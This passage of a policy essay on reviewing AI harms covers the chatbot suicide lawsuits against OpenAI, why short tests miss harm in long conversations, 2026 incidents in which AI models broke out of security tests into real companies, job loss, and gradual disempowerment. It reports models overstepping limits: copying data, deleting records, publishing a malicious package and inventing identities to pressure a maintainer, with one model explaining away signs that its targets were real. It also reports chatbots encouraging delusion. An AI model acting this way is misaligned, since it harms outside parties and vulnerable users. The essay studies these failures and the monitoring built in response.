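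The California litigation against OpenAI has grown more than it has progressed. A February 2026 court order consolidated 12 of the cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33. Judge Ethan Schulman, who is handling them in San Francisco, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

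A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that the company's design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects like any other. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still claim negligence, but they would have to show the company was careless.

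The son's estate also brought a federal case over the deaths in Connecticut. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the parallel case in state court. He refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but that decision was also procedural.

The states may have an easier task than the families, because they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. To show that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, they need evidence of what the company said and what it knew.

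### How a rare event becomes a large number

The best-known estimates of how many users show signs of distress come from OpenAI's own *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which gives the share of weekly users whose conversations contained each of three kinds of warning sign. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly (2025), so the shares convert into numbers of people as follows.

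| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would give almost 3 million people, but that is too high because some users show more than one sign. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would also give too high a yearly total, since many of the same people presumably return.

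Small detection errors could also change the estimates substantially. OpenAI notes that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the 1.2 million in the suicide row. The detector will also miss people who hide their distress, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

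Even a perfect count of users who discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT would not show how many people it had harmed. Distress is common, and some people open a chatbot because they are distressed. Suppose 1.2 million users discuss such plans in a given week. The conversations could harm 1% of them (12,000 people), help 2% (24,000), or have no effect, and the count would still be 1.2 million.

The figures show how many people a small improvement or mistake could affect. That is reason enough for a reviewer to test a model's answers to suicidal users without first settling the question of causation.

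### Why short tests miss slow harm

Reviews missed these harms partly because of the reviews' scope. A single suicide falls far below the severity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and deaths in separate households do not meet California's single-incident condition. But scope can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already testing answers about suicide before the April update. Those tests were badly suited to long conversations.

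In the simplest safety test, a tester sends a model one message and grades the reply. Suppose Parley gives a dangerous reply to one message in a thousand from a distressed user. A tester who sends ten messages has about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous reply, while a user who sends a thousand over several months has a 63% chance. If the chance of a bad reply is *p* and the user sends *n* messages, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

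This calculation assumes that every reply is independent of the ones before it, which is probably too optimistic. A chatbot's earlier replies become part of its input, so if it has accepted a user's delusion for a hundred messages, it may be more likely to accept the next step too. In August 2025 OpenAI described such breakdowns and said it was working to make its safeguards hold in long conversations. It was also researching how to carry a warning from one chat into the next, so that if a user expressed suicidal intent, the chatbot could take it into account in later chats.

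Conversations can harm a user over time even when no single reply is dangerous. Habib's father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the word "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The word itself is innocent. If the family's account is right, the harm came from where the conversations led, and a grader who read any one page might see only a keen student and a patient teacher.

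### Do the new tests work?

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests for future models. The emotional reliance tests check for replies that encourage a user to become attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, for example, the model should respond kindly but encourage them to keep up contact with real people. OpenAI also built a set of long conversations based on real situations, choosing those in which a model was most likely to fail.

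More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Some graded over 1,800 replies, comparing a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests comparing the new version with the previous GPT-5 and estimated the change in ChatGPT's everyday use.

| Area | Fewer undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Automated score, old to new | Fewer failures, automated test | Fewer failures in everyday use |
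|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The figures in the fourth column are calculated from the scores. For emotional reliance, for example, the failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%.

All the measures improved, but the clinicians' ratings showed smaller gains than the automated tests. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because they used different older models as baselines. There is still reason to trust the clinicians more, because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them both to train the model and to track its performance. A high automated score may partly reflect that the model has learned the guides, just as the April update had learned to please the people rating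 it.

Clinicians are not a perfect standard either. Two of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Some of the disagreement may be about what good care looks like.

The results from everyday use are the most relevant, but OpenAI published the reductions without the starting rates. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first would leave ten times as many bad replies. The failure rates in the automated tests can't be used as the missing rates, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests and warned in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that the error rates do not represent average use. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in the long conversations.

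All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and it measures the model's replies rather than what happened to the users. A reply the clinicians liked may have done nothing for the person who received it. OpenAI has at least kept testing for self-harm and emotional reliance, and its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports on both. Habib died almost six months after the October improvements. If the allegations are true, the safeguards failed in the kind of long, gradual exchange that OpenAI had set out to make safer, though one case cannot show how often they fail.

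### Benefits to users, and who was already ill

The main argument against restricting these conversations is that they may help people. OpenAI believes ChatGPT can support users as they work through their feelings and can guide them toward friends, family or professional care. This is plausible, particularly for someone who is awake late at night and has told nobody else how they feel. If a reviewer counted only harms, Parley's developer might make it end every conversation that mentioned suicide, and some users would lose the only place where they had talked honestly about their feelings.

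A reviewer should therefore count the benefits too, but the evidence for them has the same problem as the evidence for the harms. A million or more people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, but that figure doesn't prove that it saves lives or that it causes deaths. The benefits also justify chatbots in general better than they justify any particular version. After the April rollback, users still had a sympathetic chatbot, but its responses were more balanced. If a safer version keeps most of the benefits, they don't justify releasing the more dangerous one.

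The selection objection, that people in a crisis may use chatbots heavily because they are already unwell, is harder to answer. The lawsuits give mixed evidence on it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder, so his illness could explain at least some of what happened. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Habib's family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

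According to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Joe Ceccanti, the 48-year-old in the California motion, was an early user of ChatGPT who had no problems with it at first and developed delusions after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. This rough before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a history of heavy use alone. But something else in his life could have changed at the same time, and the account comes from his widow's lawyers. Lawsuits are also a biased sample because they leave out users who had no problems.

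OpenAI could study the question more directly than any court. It already releases updates in stages, so it could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users a few weeks early and compare how often signs of crisis appear in the two groups. Because the groups would be random, existing illness could not explain a difference between them. It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard that the company knew to work, but a short delay is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the safeguard works.

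Selection, the possibility that people in distress are especially likely to seek out a chatbot, is a weaker defense for a developer than it looks. If it occurs, the developer has less reason to believe that ChatGPT caused their distress, but it also has good reason to expect distressed users.

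## Harm to outsiders caused by the safety tests themselves

In 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of organizations that had no part in the tests being run to find out how dangerous the models were. Most reviews of AI systems cover harm that begins after the public gets access.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. A tester invents a company, hides secret information (the "flag") on its simulated network and instructs the model to break in and get it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, to measure its full ability. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model can't reach real people's or companies' systems.

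### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on July 30. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, so Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed.

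| Model | Who was affected | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside parties that Anthropic has not named | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth; the model broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target; the model copied user data and deleted records | It recognized the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
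| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious software package, including a security company's, whose live database the model then entered | It mostly explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | A company unrelated to the exercise, which the model found after scanning about 9,000 targets | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built all four tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag or say what to do if it found that it had internet access.

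The damage could have been worse, because anyone could have downloaded the package. Mythos 5 published it in the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and it stayed there for about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. In September, it called the behavior misaligned after all, finding that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and biased in interpreting evidence. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for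 only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the attacks and no goal beyond the exercise.

The research model stopped the attack, but that offers limited reassurance, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript.

The new judgment affects who should deal with the problem. A technician can close an open connection, which is a fault in one test, but recklessness could appear wherever the model is used. Anthropic thinks recklessness is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on.

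### Meta, Google and the British government's tester

Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) adds that the model reportedly made changes inside the unnamed company's internal system. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, which said it was the same error that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta's quoted statement does not describe the model's instructions or give any judgment of its behavior.

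In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, also during Irregular's tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the exercise involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and that nobody had intended the model to have internet access. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it recognized that the companies were real, and it retrieved no information, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Google's statement covered the testing process and its contact with the victims. It is not public whether Google considers the behavior misaligned, or exactly what Gemini was told in its instructions about its surroundings.

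OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that Irregular's faulty set-up had also let OpenAI's models into a real website. This one supplier's mistake had therefore affected outsiders through four developers' models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for a security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise, in 10 of which a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

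### What the testers checked beforehand

None of these organizations has described an independent review, before the tests, of the risk to people outside them. Some had made narrower checks.

Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real company or website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that this check, a small review of harm to third parties, missed a little-known domain. A second check, on whether the network was sealed, would have made that mistake harmless.

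Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on the test environment being configured correctly and had few other safeguards if it wasn't. In the spring, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side could easily have assumed that the other had checked the connection.

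AISI came closest to weighing the risk of internet access in advance. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The public account doesn't make clear whether AISI considered people such as the software maintainer in its original decision. It is also not public whether Meta or Google asked about outsiders before their tests.

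### Reviews that begin too late

The harm came from gathering evidence for a release review, so even a perfect decision about release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI might never have made such a decision, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Some current rules cover testing and internal use, but mostly for much larger harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Risk Reports both cover some internal models, but a break-in that exposes a few hundred rows of data falls far below either company's main thresholds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal evaluations.

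The law has a similar gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These intrusions were too small to count as catastrophic, and they probably wouldn't have required an incident report either. The EU's Code of Practice is broader, since it asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, but it is less clear how this applies to a prototype that never reaches the market.

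The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, names the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. Yet according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report incidents only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft predates the disclosure of the break-in, which may explain the mismatch. Some exemption makes sense, because a test that makes a model misbehave inside a sealed simulation has worked as intended, and requiring developers to report every such result would overwhelm the regulator. But the exemption should not cover misbehavior that reaches outside the simulation.

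### "Subjects or others"

The Common Rule, a US research ethics regulation, has a requirement that fits these incidents fairly well. Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others" to the review board, their own officials and the government. HHS's guidance treats a problem as reportable, even if nobody was hurt, when it was unexpected, was at least possibly related to the research, and suggests that the research puts people at greater risk than previously recognized. HHS suggests that researchers tell the board within two weeks for most such problems, or one week if a serious injury is involved, and that the institution tell the government within a month after that.

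The rule doesn't apply to these tests because they were not research on human subjects. Suppose an equivalent rule required developers to report unexpected risks that a test posed to outsiders, first to an independent reviewer and then to a government office. The two-week deadline would have applied as follows.

| Incident | When someone knew | First report due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
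| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Late May, when a team saw unauthorized internet access | By mid-June | The break-in at Hugging Face began around July 10 |
| Anthropic's first three | July 24 | August 7 | Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27, and had reached two of them by July 30 |
| Google | End of July | Mid-August | Google contacted the victims and confirmed the incidents publicly on September 18 |
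| Anthropic's fourth | August, seven months after the event | Two weeks after discovery | Anthropic notified those affected and disclosed the incident in September |

The duty would have made the most difference at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team noticed that a model had reached the internet without permission and was leaving messages for other agents, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't grasp the significance of this. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and the break-in followed within days. A report in June would have given a reviewer about four weeks to ask why the model could reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The reviewer might also have missed the significance, but would at least have been responsible for assessing it.

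The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents didn't require public disclosure. Under an IRB-style rule, the public might still have heard nothing, because a confidential report to a reviewer and a regulator would satisfy the rule. Other developers also need to learn from such reports. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, made this argument about OpenAI's break-in. A government office that received one developer's report could warn everyone else using the same supplier.

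A weakness of the duty is that its deadline starts at discovery, which gives companies a reason not to look for break-ins. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke in during January and nobody noticed until August. An equivalent rule for AI would also need to require monitoring, which is feasible because test logs record what the model does.

### Changes since July

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a monitor that blocks a model's action if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. It has asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test, confirm that the task is solvable, and watch each run live. Prompts should now include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a claim that there is no internet access. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks and with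 access to staff and transcripts, though this review comes after the harm.

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. In August, it also promised to review how it approves internet access and the use of reduced safeguards in outside tests.

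Irregular wants to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. AISI will require testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also auditing past tests and adding live monitoring.

These measures should make the same accident less likely. But the organizations running the tests still decide how much risk to accept on behalf of strangers, and the announced changes don't give an outside reviewer the power to stop a test before it starts.

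### Would more review delay the discovery of dangers?

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If a committee needed two weeks to approve each one, developers would learn about dangerous abilities later or do less testing. Attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate how much a model could help them, leaving the public to bear the risk after release. Irregular also reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

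Testers run thousands of simulations before a release, so even a rate of one incident in 10,000 matters. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In AISI's exercise, which had open internet access and a sometimes misconfigured task, it was 10 in 122, or about 8%.

The objection is strong against requiring a full committee review of every test, but much weaker against checks matched to the risk. Confirming that a sealed network is sealed takes little time and doesn't make the test less realistic, and it would have prevented all the incidents in Irregular's environments. For tests that need the internet, a reviewer could approve the design once, with limits on what the model may contact, and review it again when a much more capable model arrives. AISI's experience suggests that the second review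 matters. AISI began its exercise on July 25, four days after OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests.

Accidents also cause delays. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for part of the summer, and OpenAI delayed training runs after the Hugging Face break-in.

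## Job loss, dependence and other harms with no single cause

An occupation may shrink slowly, or people may lose the habit of making decisions that software makes faster. Investigators can't trace these harms to a particular model and day, as they can when a model breaks into a company during a security test. Many AI systems contribute to them, together with the employers, schools and governments that adopt the systems, and the effects may appear years after anyone reviewed the systems. Reviewers who assess one system at a time can therefore apply their rules correctly to every system and still fail to prevent the harm.

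### A hundred approvals and one large harm

Suppose a regulator examines any AI system likely to eliminate at least 10,000 jobs, and a hundred companies each release a system that eliminates 9,000. The regulator examines none of them, although together they eliminate 900,000 jobs, 90 times the threshold.

If each of *n* systems does an amount of harm *h* and the threshold is *T*, every system passes as long as *h* is below *T*. But the total harm, *nh*, exceeds the threshold once *n* is larger than *T*/*h*. Here *T*/*h* is about 1.1, so two systems are enough to exceed it.

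The regulator could lower the threshold. To keep a hundred systems from eliminating 10,000 jobs in total, it would have to examine every system that eliminates 100 or more, which would probably include a lot of ordinary office software. It would also need to know how many systems would be released. If a thousand companies each released one, the threshold would have to fall to ten jobs.

Adding up the harms also assumes that each system eliminates different jobs, but competing products often eliminate the same ones. Suppose a hundred chatbots, including the imaginary Parley, could each replace the same 900,000 tutors. If Parley's developer withdrew it, schools would buy another chatbot and the tutors would still lose their work. Measured by the difference its withdrawal would make, each chatbot contributes nothing, so the total is zero even though 900,000 people are out of work. A reviewer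 who asks only whether the job losses would happen anyway will correctly answer yes for every chatbot and never find anyone responsible.

Small effects can also compound, even when a reviewer could hardly object to any one of them. If each of a hundred systems cut the remaining time people spend asking one another for advice by 1%, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original time would be left.

### The missing office jobs

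Job loss is the best-documented example, though the evidence is less clear than headlines suggest. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

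The researchers concluded that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than hiring them and later laying them off. This makes the harm harder to trace, because a graduate who never gets an interview has no dismissal letter and no way to find out which software, if any, does the work instead.

The 1.5 million figure is the full gap between the actual number of jobs and the old trend, not an estimate of the jobs AI has taken. The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, because interest rates have risen and companies have been reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. The size of the gap also depends on the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by the Burning Glass economist Gad Levanon, extended the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year and found a shortfall of roughly 3 million. The two estimates may define white-collar work differently, but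 the choice of starting year can evidently change the result a lot.

The timing also counts against blaming AI for the whole decline. The decline began in spring 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized their offices around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a sequence that fits the timing better. In 2023, companies cut back after hiring too many people in 2021 and 2022, then streamlined their work to cope with smaller staffs and found they could keep trimming. By 2025 and 2026, they were either using AI to increase the savings or expecting to do so soon.

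Other findings are more directly related to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of an industry's postings, a 5% fall would take the share to 19%. That is a small change, but it affects people who need a first job to qualify for later ones.

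A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found larger effects among new graduates. For those most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Because the paper looks at exposure by college major, a general slowdown explains its results less well than it explains the 1.5 million gap. The results could still partly reflect overhiring, if the most exposed majors lead to industries that hired too many people in 2021.

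The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research finds some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers, but attributes other layoffs to pandemic overhiring or to companies wanting to free up cash for AI investment. This cautious view seems about right, but layoffs that fund AI investment are hard to classify. A worker laid off to help pay for a data center has lost the job because of AI, even though no AI system does that job.

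Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for a third of the gap, or 500,000 jobs. If a hundred systems shared the responsibility equally, each would account for 5,000, half of the imaginary regulator's threshold. Some of the harm could not be attributed to any existing system, because a company may stop hiring when it expects next year's model to do the work, and nobody can review that model yet.

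Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, initially in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so companies whose release reviews have no threshold for lost jobs are at least involved in retraining. But the group has no power over what they release. The partnerships are also a reason to want independent estimates of job losses, although others can easily repeat a comparison of employment with its trend.

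### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The same pattern could do more than cost people their jobs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary, incremental progress in AI could permanently deprive humanity of control over its future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
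2. People keep these systems working in their interest in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labor and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
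6. If they all drift in the same direction, people eventually can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with coffee. Shops supply coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labor has made up around 60% for over a century. Companies therefore serve human wants without anyone ordering them to. Likewise, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, that reason would largely disappear.

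Harms such as job loss and dependence on AI can arise even if nobody is malicious or careless. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to a firm that doesn't. Families and employers stop paying to train people for work they expect AI to take over, so fewer people have the skills to do it, and dependence on AI grows before AI does the work better than people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or government payments, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Economic growth could hide this change. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

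*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving once it could do half of all office work, employers would still need people for the rest, and those people could still strike, spend and pay taxes. AI progress shows no sign of stopping, but these scenarios need it to continue until machines are better than people at nearly all cognitive work.

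Another objection is that people own AI companies, so the profits go to people, who can spend them on what people want. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in their milder outcome, but they expect owners to hand over decisions as well as work, because AI would act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to supervise. The objection seems to depend mainly on whether owners keep making decisions, since a shareholder who has delegated every decision to software, and would lose money by taking any back, still legally owns the company but has little control over it.

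The claim about governments is also open to doubt. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and it remains a democracy. So laws and habits can outlast the economic pressures that helped create them, at least for a while and in a country that was democratic before the money arrived. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its citizens to work. Voters could also decide to act while they still have influence, but the fifth step is that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the will to act. This is possible, but the paper only describes the mechanism and doesn't estimate how strong it would be.

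These objections leave the conclusion uncertain but not absurd. They also don't help a reviewer who assesses one system at a time, because every model involved could be honest, obedient and safe by every test in its system card. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about gradual loss of control. No single agent or event causes it, so much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

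Gradual disempowerment meets most of OpenAI's five criteria for a Tracked Category. Researchers have described a causal pathway, the harm would be about as severe as possible, tools from 2021 could not produce it, and Kulveit and colleagues call it effectively irreversible. It fails mainly because no test of a single model could measure it, so it seems a good candidate for OpenAI's Research Categories.

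### Why a railway did not have to account for the oil

The best argument for leaving such harms out of a review comes from American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court decided which effects such a study must cover.

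*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes a dispute over a proposed railway in Utah. A group of counties and a railroad wanted to build an 88-mile line connecting the Uinta Basin, where companies extract crude oil, to the national rail network, so that the oil could reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, studied and authorized the line, but did not fully analyze the extra drilling in the basin or the refining on the coast. A federal appeals court ruled that it should have, reasoning that the railway's purpose was to increase oil production and that the board could refuse a line whose harms outweighed its benefits.

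The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that all eight justices who took part agreed on the result. Four joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, and the other three gave narrower reasons.

Kavanaugh began with the statute, which covers the effects of the proposed project. Wells and refineries are separate projects that other people would start in other places and at other times. According to *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026), the Court accepted that their effects might be foreseeable but held that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". The board also does not regulate oil wells or refineries, and in the Court's view, an agency that has no power to prevent an effect is not a legally relevant cause of it.

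Two practical arguments supported this. Other federal, state, local and tribal agencies would have to approve the drilling and refining, so someone would examine those harms anyway. Opponents of projects, whether or not they cared about the environment, had also been using gaps in these studies to delay construction. The Court therefore told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choice about where its study should end.

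Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three, asked only whether the agency could act on the information. She thought the board had no power to reject a railway over the harm done by what the trains carried, so studying that harm would have served no purpose.

This is a strong argument for a division of labor. A railway board that tried to predict every well and refinery would be guessing at decisions that better-informed agencies would make later. If each agency examines the part it understands and controls, every harm gets one competent review, and no project has to wait for five separate reviews. For AI, the developer would be responsible for its model, the school for how it uses the model, and the legislature for what happens to the tutors.

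### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The comparison depends on which harm a reviewer is considering. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) notes that under the Court's ruling, agencies must still study some distant effects. If mud from a building site flows down a river and kills fish many miles away, that effect belongs in the study, because no other project comes between the site and the fish. The table applies the Court's main reasons to two of Parley's harms.

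| The Court's reason | The railway's oil | Displaced tutors | Shifted opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's project causes the harm | Yes, oil companies drill and refine | Yes, schools and families stop hiring | Mostly no; Parley's own conversations cause it |
| The reviewer can't prevent it | Yes, the board doesn't regulate oil | Only partly; the developer chooses what to sell and to whom | No; the developer can retrain or withdraw Parley |
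| Another body will review it | Yes, according to the Court | Usually no | Usually no |

The tutors' lost work resembles the refining in *Seven County*, and the shift in opinion resembles the mud. A reviewer who follows that case could leave out the lost work but would have trouble leaving out the shift in opinion, even if a dozen other chatbots were contributing to it.

The argument about control also doesn't apply well to an AI developer. A railroad is a common carrier and can't turn away lawful freight, which the Court mentioned as a further reason to excuse the board. A developer can refuse customers, limit what its model will do and set conditions of use. It can't control a school's budget, but it could decide not to market Parley as a replacement for staff.

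The largest difference is that no other agency exists to review most cumulative harms from AI. An oil company needs permits before it drills, but a school generally needs nobody's approval to buy a chatbot subscription and cancel its tutoring contract. The Court's reasoning depends on other agencies reviewing what the board leaves out.

Kranz and Perls doubt that the assumption holds even for pollution. Most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time, so each agency may approve its own part without anyone examining the combined burden on a town. They also report that, within days of the ruling, the Interior Department approved the expansion of a Montana coal mine and stated that it did not have to analyze the burning of the coal, over which it had no control. All the coal was to go to Japan and South Korea, so no American agency would regulate the burning.

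Some lawyers also reject the Court's account of causation. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) points out that courts in injury cases have long held people responsible for other people's foreseeable acts. A landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a later burglary, even though the burglar chose to commit it. On that view, a developer that advertised Parley to schools as a cheaper tutor could not dismiss the lost jobs as the result of somebody else's project.

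Finally, *Seven County* limits what courts can *require*, but an agency may still look further. The US research rule on long-range effects is stricter because it bars review boards from counting such harms at all, and nothing in the Court's reasoning supports a ban of that kind. NEPA also requires only a study and does not make an agency reject a harmful project. The case for a narrow scope is stronger when a finding would block a release than when a developer would only have to record it.

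### Reviewing the sector instead of the system

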